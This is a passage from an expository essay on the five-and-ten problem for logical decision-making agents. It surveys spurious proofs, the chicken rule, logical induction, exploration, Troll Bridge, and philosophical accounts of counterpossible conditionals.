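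This agent ranks false sentences and still gives provably equivalent sentences the same value. Whether its valuation is hyperintensional depends on what "equivalent" means. If arithmetic is the same in every possible world, neither A() = 5 nor A() = 10 is true in any world, so an agent that values them differently is making a hyperintensional distinction. But we could also count as a world any mathematical structure in which the axioms of PA are true. By another theorem of Gödel's, every sentence that PA does not refute is true in some such structure. The agent therefore takes the five in some of these structures, although they contain extra "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, and some sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers are false in them. If we use these structures as the worlds, the valuation is intensional. On this answer to the five-step argument, the third step is false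 for a narrower kind of equivalence, but the untaken acts are still impossible in the ordinary sense.

The agent needs an oracle to get past the chicken rule, because it has to know that PA refutes none of its options, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. Slepnev says the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". An agent without an oracle can stop searching after a fixed time, but it is then an ordinary program that halts, and PA refutes every action it doesn't take.

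Benson-Tilsen also worries that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and finds it unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. But a search that begins with the best outcome for every act amounts to playing chicken, and by Benson-Tilsen's theorem, no other order guarantees the best result. The paper takes this as a small piece of evidence that logically omniscient agents cannot avoid the sabotage. The evidence is limited because the theorem applies only to agents with a known search order in universes where PA can prove the actual outcome of each act.

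### Searches with a limit

An agent without an oracle has to limit its search, say to proofs of at most n symbols. PA refutes every untaken act, but the agent won't find the refutations if they are all longer than n symbols. A chicken rule with the same limit ensures that they are. If PA had a refutation of at most n symbols, the agent would find it and do the act, and PA would be unsound.

Such an agent can value the bills correctly in the three-bill case, because the proofs that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10 are short. But PA now also proves that A() = 5 and A() = 10 are equivalent, though the proof is very long. Because the agent's values depend on which proofs are short, it gives different values to sentences that its own theory proves equivalent. Its valuation is therefore hyperintensional even by the narrower standard that the agent with an oracle respects.

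Short proofs are a doubtful basis for valuing actions. Slepnev objects that the limit on proof length is a "magic constant" that one cannot derive from the universe's program. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more direct problem. Even if the correct proof is short in one universe, we could replace that universe's program with one that provably does the same thing but is much harder to predict. A correct proof may then have to account for the added complexity, while a spurious proof need not, because it relies on the agent's not doing the act, so the shortest proof will be spurious.

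An agent cannot protect itself by checking its proofs, either. The post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that a certain act is best, the agent does that act. Otherwise, it decides what to do on its own. A malicious proof searcher can then supply a spurious proof that passes every check. The post credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

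A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested calling a conditional "silly" if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first part or prove its second part. Another commenter replied that someone could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on how the system lists its proofs.

Garrabrant later made a conjecture along similar lines. Roughly, if PA has a much shorter proof of φ → ψ than of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is what would really be the case if φ were. Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents in a simplified form:

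```
U():
  if A() = 1, return 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not
  otherwise return 5

A():
  if PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10, return 1
  otherwise return 2
```

PA proves that act 1 would return 0, even though PA is consistent and so it seems clear that act 1 would return 10. The proof supposes that the agent does act 1 and does not get 0. Then PA must be consistent, by the universe's code, and the agent must have found a PA proof that A() = 1 → U() = 10, by the agent's code. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent does act 1, and hence that U() = 10. But the universe returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which is a contradiction. So if the agent does act 1, it gets 0.

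PA does not prove that act 1 yields 10, because it cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would do act 1 and get 0. The agent therefore does act 2 and gets 5. By Garrabrant's conjecture this is the right choice, since PA proves that act 1 yields 0 and does not prove that it doesn't. The example also works for agents with limited searches. As the limit n grows, the length of the proof that act 1 yields 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, while any proof that act 1 yields 10 is longer than n.

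Eisenstat's example is more troubling than the one with High, Med and Low. PA does not refute act 1, and it proves exactly one payoff for it, so the act meets the condition that the chicken rule exists to secure. The payoff still seems to be wrong. One could say that our intuition is unreliable in such a peculiar case, but the post gives a reason to trust it. The proof infers from the agent's doing act 1 that its search must have succeeded, and from this that PA is inconsistent. The search is the cause of the act, so this inference runs backwards, from an effect to its cause. Someone who asks what would happen if the agent did act 1 does not usually mean to change the facts that lead up to the act, let alone the consistency of arithmetic. (The Troll Bridge problem raises a similar difficulty for agents that use probabilities.)

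The post *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue proof length as a guide. For a set of axioms S, let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The value of φ is then

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, φ gets a value of 0.99. The formula is meant for inconsistent sets of axioms, from which one can prove every sentence and its negation. In Eisenstat's case, the post takes the axioms of PA and adds that PA is consistent and that the agent does act 1. It is easy to prove from these axioms that the agent gets 10. A proof that it gets 0 has to use the second incompleteness theorem, so it is longer. The value of "the agent gets 10" is therefore close to 1, as it should be.

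The longer the shortest proof of a contradiction, the closer the values can get to 0 or 1. If that proof has length N, every value is at least 1/(N + 2) and at most (N + 1)/(N + 2). The post suggests that this may be an advantage. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's proof is long, but hardly anything about what it would be like if 1 + 1 were 3. However, the formula does not capture how mathematicians reasoned sensibly for years from the axioms of naive set theory, even though those axioms lead quickly to Russell's paradox.

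Eisenstat found a counterexample to a version of this proposal too. Let X be a claim in arithmetic that has nothing to do with the decision and has no short proof or disproof. Act a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and any other act yields 5. The agent does a only if it finds a short proof in PA that a yields 10. It finds none, so it does something else and gets 5. Assume instead that it does a, and also that PA is sound. Then the agent must have found a proof that a yields 10, and whatever PA proves is true, so a yields 10. This argument is very short and works equally well if X is false, so the agent's choice would appear to determine whether an unrelated claim in arithmetic is true.

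The author added a note to the post saying that the revised proposal fails. But one participant in the discussion was willing to accept the result, because an agent seems to need some reasoning from its act back to mathematical facts in order to handle related algorithms. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent is supposed to infer from its own output something about the program it shares with its twin. A rule against all backward inference would also block this inference, and nobody in the discussion offers a rule that allows one and forbids the other. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. To do so, it has to replace probabilities with a more general kind of "valuation".

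### The material-conditional objection

A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that spurious proofs arise only because people "hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if" so that they can use existing proof systems. (Linear logic treats premises as resources that an argument uses up.) The commenter finds it impressive that the substitution works as well as it does, and is not surprised that it has limits. Almost any other approach would avoid the five-and-ten problem by default, so avoiding it is little evidence that an approach handles counterfactuals correctly.

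The post's author replied that other approaches have trouble with the same problem. An evidential agent that is certain it will take the five has no defined expected value for the ten, because the calculation divides by zero. Causal decision theory gives the ten a value, but only by imagining a violation of the laws of physics. Suppose a demon searches for such violations and destroys the universe if it finds one. The demon should make no difference, since no violation ever happens, but it ruins the causal agent's estimate of every action the agent does not take. The commenter conceded that the problem was broader than they had realized, but still thought it hard only for systems with a particular vulnerability.

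The objection is right about how the spurious proof works. Step 4 uses the rule that a conditional with a false first part is true, but someone who says "if I took the ten, I would get nothing" means more than that she will not take the ten. The objection explains less of Eisenstat's first example, where PA does not refute the act and so does not prove every conditional that begins with it. The error there is in the direction of the inference, and a replacement for the material conditional would have to correct that too.

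A simple replacement avoids the problem in easy cases. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could ask what any program that outputs a would earn in its place. Some programs do output a, so the question concerns something possible, and the answers are correct in a universe that responds only to the agent's output. Benson-Tilsen sets this method aside because the paper is about agents that can recognize their own copies by deduction. The method also requires someone to find every instance of the agent first, and Nesov conceded that this is the problem itself. Demski and Garrabrant also think that dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole is most of the work.

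## Valuing actions by conditional probability under logical uncertainty

A material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false, which makes spurious proofs possible. Conditional probability has no such rule. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it will take the five and assigns the other 1% to taking the ten and getting ten dollars. It should be 99% sure of the material conditional "if I take the ten, I get nothing", because taking the five makes that conditional true. But its probability of getting nothing, given that it takes the ten, is zero.

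In evidential decision theory, the value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ u · P(U() = u | A() = a)

which is Jeffrey's desirability formula with the worlds grouped by payoff. Now let the agent be 99% sure that it will take the ten and get ten dollars. It has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.01 in "I take the five", all of it on getting five dollars. Then

V(5) = 5 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 5

and V(10) = 10, so it takes the ten. The 0.01 cancels, and a credence of one in a million would have given the same answer. The agent also has no difficulty with "I take the five and get a million dollars", to which it gives a credence of 0.

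The calculation fails if the agent becomes certain that it will not take the five. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, P(A() = 5) is then 0, so the probability of taking the five and getting any particular payoff is also 0, and the conditional probability is 0/0. Taking a limit doesn't settle the value, because the limit depends on how the agent's credence in taking the five is divided among payoffs as it shrinks to zero. If all of that credence stays on a payoff of 5, the value is 5 at every stage, but if all of it stays on a payoff of a million, the value is a million at every stage.

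A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code is certain of its output, so the method can work only for an agent that is unsure what it will do. (Some philosophers think that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for its own acts at all.)

### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose algorithm we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the algorithm computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and we haven't had time to do the same. We could work out the parity of the digit by thought alone, but not how the coin landed. Our doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, and so is a deterministic agent's doubt about whether A() = 5.

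Ordinary probability theory does not allow this doubt. It requires that if one sentence implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

Logical induction replaces this requirement with a weaker one that treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) interprets a probability of 50% on day n to mean that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

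Traders bet against these prices. We value a trader's shares on day n in every "world" that the theorems published by then don't rule out. A world is any assignment of true and false to sentences that gets "and", "or" and "not" right. It may be inconsistent in ways that nobody has discovered yet, so worlds where A() = 5 is true count until the published theorems rule them out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed bound while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit if the trader computes each day's trades in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can generate such prices.

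On any given day, the prices of two equivalent sentences may differ. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares the price of a sentence φ with that of its double negation, ¬¬φ, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the gap. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.46, it trades 0.06 of a share and gains 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 dollars, whether φ is true or false. A logical inductor can't let these gains grow without limit, so the squares of the daily gaps must have a finite sum, and the gap must shrink to zero. But the logical induction criterion would still allow a gap of 0.50 on each of a thousand days, which would cost the market only 250 dollars.

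The price of each sentence is guaranteed to converge. In the limit the prices are coherent, so theorems of PA have price 1, refutable sentences have price 0, and sentences that PA proves equivalent have the same price. There is also a guarantee about finite days, but it covers only sequences of sentences. If a fast program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are so long that the deductive process falls further and further behind. The theorem gives no bound on how long the prices take to get close. So there is no guarantee that a given sentence has a good price on a given day, or that two equivalent sentences have similar prices that day.

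Even the agreement in the limit covers only what PA can prove. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. This is true of the sentences about which action an agent takes if the agent has a halting oracle and follows the chicken rule, which makes it take any action that PA proves it won't take. The prices of its untaken actions never fall to zero, so it never has to divide by zero. If the agent is an ordinary program that halts, PA refutes the sentence for every untaken action, and the prices of those sentences all go to zero.

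A logical inductor's prices are hyperintensional only while it is ignorant, at least for sentences that PA proves equivalent. The values of two such sentences can stay different even as their prices converge. In the three-bill case, where the agent takes the twenty, suppose that A() = 5 and A() = 10 each have a price of 0.01 on one day and 0.0001 on a later day. If all of each act's price is always on its correct payoff, the two acts are worth 5 and 10 on both days. If the prices reach zero, the two acts no longer have values to compare.

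The theory also does not guarantee that the values are correct in the meantime. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the prices conditional on a sentence ψ form a logical inductor for the theory that results from adding ψ. If ψ is refutable, that theory is inconsistent. Once the deductive process exposes the contradiction, no worlds remain in which a trader's shares could be worth anything, so no trader can make further gains and any prices meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues list sensible answers to counterpossible questions among the things to want from a good reasoner, but they write that it is "interesting but unclear" whether a logical inductor can give such answers.

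### Low estimates that confirm themselves

A small credence in an untaken act is enough to give the act a value, but the value may be absurd. Compare the agent that takes the ten with a second agent:

| Sentence | First agent's credence | Second agent's credence |
|---|---|---|
| I take the five and get 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| I take the ten and get 10 | 0.99 | 0 |
| I take the ten and get 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
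| **Value of the five** | 5 | 5 |
| **Value of the ten** | 10 | 0 |

The second agent takes the five and gets five dollars, as it expected. If it faces the same choice every day, it will take the five every day and continue to predict accurately. Its one inaccurate belief is about what would happen if it took the ten, and it never tests that belief because it never takes the ten.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that a logical inductor can get stuck in the same way. On day n, the agent takes the five if its expected payoff given that act is higher than its expected payoff given taking the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It uses conditional contracts, which are void if their condition is false, to hold the estimate for the five at about 5 and the estimate for the ten at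 about 0, so the agent takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because its bets on the five were accurate and its bets on the ten are void, and it does the same the next day. Nobody can profit by correcting the estimate for the ten, because a bet against it is also void.

This is the first of the two obstacles, that untaken actions cannot be observed. The argument shows only that some logical inductors fail. When a reader asked whether the rich trader was representative, the reply was that researchers often have to look at the worst case because the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse.

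The failure also depends on what the agent has proved. PA easily proves that taking the ten pays 10. According to another comment on the post, the agent would do fine in this example if its prices always respected propositional logic and gave probability 1 to whatever the process had already proved. The second agent then couldn't assign its 0.01 to "I take the ten and get 0". But probabilities were meant to handle problems in which the agent can't prove the payoffs in time, and this fix doesn't help with those.

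Adding more uncertainty doesn't fix the estimate either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it has probably gone insane, and other bad things will follow. So it goes left, perhaps only for this reason. The uncertainty is reasonable and the conditional probabilities may well be accurate, but they describe what happens after a malfunction, while the agent wanted to know about the path itself.

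### Random exploration

The obvious remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent does each act with at least some small probability ε. Garrabrant implements this with the agent's own credences, so that if its credence in an act is below ε, it does that act. This is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. With ε = 0.02, the second agent takes the ten because its credence in doing so is only 0.01. It gets ten dollars, the contracts on the ten take effect for once, and whoever bet on a payoff of 0 loses money. In the long run the agent takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of days.

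The agent has to actually explore, not merely believe that it might. In a discussion of *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant remarks that uncertainty without exploration would be worse, because the uncertainty would be unjustified. The exploration also has to be unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the agent could tell it was not exploring today, it could treat today as a different case and ignore what it had learned.

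Exploration can be very harmful. If one option is disastrous and the agent tries it with probability 0.01 at each decision, its chance of getting through 500 decisions unharmed is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Real agents have no reset button, as Garrabrant says, and some experiments, such as shutting oneself off, are irreversible. The agent might instead simulate worlds in which its random numbers came out differently and learn from the explorations there, but then it has to assume that its environment isn't also learning from those worlds.

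A deeper problem is that doing something at random may not have the same results as doing it on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft may benefit the applicant, since the interviewer can't foresee it or may dismiss it as an anomaly. But the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled habit of stealing. The applicant would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about stealing from its random exploration.

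Garrabrant turns this into a numerical problem. The agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus 100 times the probability its logical inductor assigned to it taking the five. If it almost always takes the ten, that probability is close to 0 and it earns about 10. If it almost always takes the five, it earns about 105. But each day the probability is already fixed when the agent acts, and the inductor can't predict whether the agent will explore. So whatever the agent usually does, it earns five dollars more on a given day by taking the ten than by taking the five. It therefore learns to take the ten and misses the large reward.

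Whether this counts as a mistake depends on one's decision theory. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent is right to take the ten, since today's act can't change a probability that is already in place. But the example does show that exploration changes the quantity the agent is estimating. Garrabrant says that a true source of randomness in effect lets an agent implement causal decision theory, because conditioning on a random act is much like intervening from outside to change what the agent does. The agent therefore no longer values acts evidentially, as it set out to do. Similarly, an agent that starts out cooperating with an opponent who tries to imitate it will find that it does better when it randomly defects, because the opponent can't predict those defections. The agent then learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect defection.

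Bell, Linsefors and colleagues have a more general result about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They show that learners that choose by estimated value can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only acts that are optimal given that the learner follows that policy. Always taking the five is not ratifiable in Garrabrant's problem, because an agent with that policy could earn five dollars more on any day by taking the ten.

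Exploration doesn't help with Garrabrant's other obstacle, which he calls "no updatelessness for computations". The agent knows the value of a bit b, but a much more powerful predictor doesn't. The agent keeps whichever bill it takes, the five or the ten. If b = 1, it also gets 100 dollars times the probability the predictor assigns to its taking the five if b were 0. The best policy is to take the five when b = 0 and the ten when b = 1, which earns 5 or 110 dollars, an average of 57.50. Always taking the ten earns an average of 10. But an agent that knows b is 0 has no reason to care what the predictor thinks, and one that knows b is 1 can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0. It therefore takes the ten either way, although before learning b it would have wanted to commit to the better policy.

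An updateless agent would choose a whole policy using the beliefs it had before it learned b. According to Garrabrant, nobody knew how to do this with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor's beliefs do not come from a prior that one can return to. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* fails because it makes the agent updateless about which logical theory it is in, when it needed to be updateless about the results of computations. Benson-Tilsen proposes a way to train inductors to predict the results of actions, but thinks it probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals too.

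### The Troll Bridge problem

The second agent assigned a low value to the ten through bad luck, since other credences would also have obeyed the laws of probability. In the Troll Bridge problem, which rests on results by Sam Eisenstat, the agent has a proof of its low estimate. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge holds, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10.

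The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. If either crossing or not crossing has probability 0, the agent takes that action. This rule is a version of the chicken rule and prevents division by zero. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the higher expected value, and it doesn't cross if the two are tied. The only reason for crossing that the troll regards as bad is that the agent's probability of crossing was 0.

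Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out the first five steps of this argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves P, and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if its probability of crossing was 0 or if crossing had the higher expected value.
3. If the probability was above 0, crossing had an expected value of −10, because the agent is certain of whatever PA proves. Not crossing is worth 0, so crossing did not have the higher value.
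4. The probability of crossing was therefore 0, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent is now certain that crossing would get it −10, and it wades through the stream.

The agent's probability of an explosion, conditional on crossing, is 1, no matter how confident it is that its own reasoning is sound. If that probability were 10%, the agent would value crossing at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and would cross. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If an explosion lost the agent only a millionth of a point, it would still give up the chance of 10 to avoid it.

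The agent is wrong to decide whether to cross based on what crossing would imply about its reasoning. The inference itself can be defended, since someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to conclude that something had gone wrong with its reasoning, and to expect an explosion. A chess player would be making the same mistake as the agent if she saw that she could force checkmate by putting her queen in danger, and then reasoned, "Only bad players put their queens in danger, and a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so I'd better not." Her only reason to think the move is bad is that making it would be evidence that she is a bad player.

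Random exploration doesn't get the agent across the bridge, because the troll can count exploring as a bad reason too. An exploring logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again. That claim is less secure than the argument above, which assumes that the agent is certain of everything PA proves. Critics have objected that a limited reasoner has only the proofs it has found, and that Löb's theorem does not directly apply to those. Versions of the theorem exist for proofs of limited length, but the argument for logical inductors has more steps and needs more care.

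*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent will preserve its own properties over time, and sketches positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions are acceptable, but not for agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent may therefore be able to trust its future self and still refuse to cross the bridge.

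Troll Bridge is a reason to doubt that an agent should predict an action's consequences by conditioning on taking it. Conditioning treats the action as evidence, including evidence about the agent itself. According to a betting argument, however, a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. One suggested resolution is that the two should be equal but the agent should not calculate its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, so it would need another way to form them.

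### Bounded inductive rationality

An agent could also learn from experience which advice to follow, without asking what is probable given an act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, develops this approach for agents that face a series of decision problems and are not logically omniscient. The problems may include bets on the digits of π and games against other agents. Roughly, the agent considers hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that keep their promises of high rewards.

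In a repeated five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis might recommend taking the $5 and promise a reward of 5, while another recommends taking the $10 and promises 10. The agent has to test the second hypothesis repeatedly, and it gets the $10 each time. A hypothesis that the $10 is worthless can't prevent these tests, because hypotheses here gain influence only by promising a reward and delivering it. In the logical inductor, a rich trader could keep the agent from taking the $10 with bets that were always void.

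This agent does not need a value for "I take the five" on a day when it takes the ten. It compares hypotheses by what they promise and by their records on days when it did what they recommended. It therefore never divides by zero or has to distinguish between impossible sentences. Oesterheld also proves a "folk theorem" about which strategies such agents can converge to when they play against one another.

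Exploration can still harm an agent under this theory. An agent that tests every hypothesis infinitely often will sometimes follow bad advice, even if the tests become rarer and rarer, and after a fatal choice it can't test anything else. The requirement also concerns only the long run, so it does not determine what the agent should do on any particular day. An agent that meets the two bills only once has no record to consult. To prefer the ten for a reason, it still has to work out how much it would have received by taking the five.

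## Conditionals whose antecedents cannot be true

To work out what it would have received by taking the five, an agent could ask, "If I took the five, how much would I have?" A sentence of the form "if X were so, Y would be so" is a counterfactual conditional, with antecedent X and consequent Y. Unlike a material conditional, a counterfactual can be false when its antecedent is false. For example, even if nobody struck a certain match, it is false that the match would have turned into a frog if someone had struck it. Counterfactuals therefore look like a good way to avoid spurious proofs.

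### The similarity account

On the standard account of counterfactuals, which comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if X were so, Y would be so" is true when Y is true in all the closest worlds where X is true, meaning the possible worlds most like the actual one. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that John's train would have been on time if it hadn't snowed. To evaluate this claim, we consider the closest worlds without snow and check whether the train is on time there. The context helps to determine which worlds are close.

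This works well for a person who leaves a five-dollar bill on the table. In the closest worlds where she takes it, the bill is still worth five dollars, so "if I took the five, I would have five dollars" is true and "if I took the five, I would have a million dollars" is false.

If a program takes the ten, there are no possible worlds where A() = 5. The claim that U() = 5 in all the closest such worlds is then vacuously true, just as "all my yachts are blue" is true of someone who has no yachts. So "if I took the five, I would have five dollars" is true, but so are the versions with a million dollars and with nothing. On the similarity account, every counterpossible is vacuously true, and philosophers call the view that accepts this result vacuism.

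The similarity account gives the agent the same problem as the material conditional. If A() = 5 is true in no possible world, the account implies that taking the five leads to every payoff, even if no proof could show this. The chicken rule can't help this time, because the similarity account depends on which worlds are possible and not on what PA can prove.

Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, shows that the truth of all counterpossibles (counterfactuals with impossible antecedents) does not depend on the details of Stalnaker's or Lewis's theory. Suppose the truth of a counterfactual depends only on the set of possible worlds where its antecedent is true and the set where its consequent is true. Only the part of the second set that overlaps the first should matter, because the conditional is about what would happen if the antecedent held. If the antecedent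 is impossible, the first set is empty, so the overlap is empty too, whatever the consequent is. Counterpossibles are therefore either all true or all false. "If X were so, X would be so" should be true for every X, including impossible ones, so they are all true.

A conditional on which taking the five yields five dollars and not a million must therefore be hyperintensional, meaning that it depends on more than sets of possible worlds.

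### The dispute over vacuous truth

The best-known counterexample to vacuism comes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Nobody can square the circle, i.e. construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. The sentence "If Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared" sounds false, since the children would not have known and had more urgent worries, but it is true under the similarity account.

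Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, also gives a more general argument, which starts from disputes among set theorists about which axioms are correct. If mathematical truths are necessary, at least one side in such a dispute believes something impossible. Yet each side can work out what would be true if the other were right, without concluding that everything would be. Nolan says people can do the same in disputes about logic and metaphysics.

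Williamson replies that the Hobbes sentence is true and that our inclination to deny it is misleading. "Every golden mountain is a valley" also sounds false, but it is true because there are no golden mountains. He adds that vacuous truths can be informative. Someone who hears from a trusted source that 2 + 2 would have been 5 if Plato had been Socrates can infer that Plato could not have been Socrates. This helps the program little, because it could learn from such a sentence that it cannot take the five, but not what the five is worth.

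Williamson attributes the error to a rule of thumb. To judge a counterfactual, we suppose its antecedent, decide whether the consequent holds under that supposition, and give the whole conditional the same verdict. This usually works, but he argues that it fails in mathematics. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and conclude that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite. They accept this conditional while rejecting its consequent as absurd, even under the supposition, and so show that there is no largest prime.

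According to Berto and colleagues, the context determines which facts we hold fixed. In a proof we hold arithmetic fixed, but elsewhere we may not. Suppose someone asks me what 5 + 7 is, and I answer 11. It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got the sum wrong, and false that I would have got it right. Williamson argues that both conditionals are true. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after another eleven steps 0 would be 1, so if I gave 0 right answers, I gave 1. Berto and colleagues reply that the first conditional depends only on the facts that the question was about 5 + 7, that I said 11, and that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument also relies on the usual facts about how sums change when we subtract 1 from one of their terms, and the supposition gives us a reason not to hold those facts fixed.

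Williamson objects that one could reject almost any valid argument by appealing to context. If context could make us stop holding arithmetic fixed, the proof about primes ought to have that effect, because it makes the supposition look so untenable, yet the proof remains compelling. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that the context changes easily. But it does not show that we hold arithmetic fixed when we talk about my wrong answer, where the verdict of Berto and colleagues seems more natural.

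The program depends less on the meaning of the English word "if" than on whether some usable kind of supposition is selective, meaning that it supports some conclusions and not others. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that functional decision theory is doomed if supposing works as it does in proofs by contradiction, where anything follows from an impossibility. If the theory recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. But Williamson's own explanation assumes that people can suppose something impossible and still reach selective verdicts. He denies only that these verdicts are a reliable guide to the truth of the conditional. An agent could use them to choose without asserting any conditional. *Functional Decision Theory* similarly compares an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes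 on scratch paper, which the agent uses to evaluate acts but doesn't have to believe. But if the notes don't have to be true, we need some other standard for saying that "the five pays 5" is a better note than "the five pays a million".

### Impossible worlds

One can also keep most of the similarity account and add impossible worlds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes as "ways things could not have been". Nolan argues that a philosopher can use impossible worlds without believing in real round squares, just as most philosophers who use possible worlds do not believe in real talking donkeys.

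Berto and colleagues give a simple version of the semantics, in which a model has a set of possible and impossible worlds. At possible worlds, "not", "and" and "or" follow the usual rules. At impossible worlds, the model lists each sentence as true or false, and no rule connects the entries, so "it is raining and it is cold" may be true where "it is raining" is false. For each sentence X, the model has a relation that links a world to the worlds that are the same except that X holds. "If X were so, Y would be so" is true at a possible world when Y is true at every world linked to it by the relation for X. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true at every possible world where its premises are all true, so classical logic still holds for sentences without counterfactuals.

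We can now model the three-bill case, in which the program takes the twenty.

| World | Kind | Bill the program takes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | possible | 20 | 20 |
| v | impossible | 5 | 5 |
| w | impossible | 10 | 10 |
| x | impossible | 5 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose that from the actual world the relation for A() = 5 leads only to v, and the relation for A() = 10 leads only to w. Then taking the five would pay 5 and taking the ten would pay 10. Neither act sentence is true in any possible world, but the two have different consequences, and an agent that uses these conditionals can rank all three bills correctly.

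However, the model would be just as legitimate if the relation for A() = 5 led to x, in which case taking the five would pay a million. Adding impossible worlds makes every wrong answer available along with the right one, so the method's reliability depends on the rule for determining which of these worlds are near.

### Which impossible worlds are near

Berto and colleagues consider three constraints on the relation for X. It must lead only to worlds where X is true. If X is true at a world, the relation must lead from that world to itself, though it may lead to others too. And if X is possible, the relation must lead from a possible world only to possible worlds. This last constraint is the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which goes back to Nolan. In effect, it makes every possible world closer to the actual world than any impossible world is, which keeps impossible worlds from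 affecting ordinary counterfactuals, such as those about trains and snow.

None of the constraints excludes x. It meets the first because A() = 5 is true at x. The second doesn't apply at the actual world, where A() = 5 is false, and the third doesn't apply because A() = 5 is impossible.

The philosophers Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno go further and rank the impossible worlds. As Williamson reports their proposal, the closer of two impossible worlds is the one with fewer sentences inconsistent with the relevant background facts. If they tie, the closer world is the one that preserves more of the implications the speaker could recognize by thought alone. Williamson doubts that counting sentences gives a useful measure when each world contains infinitely many of them.

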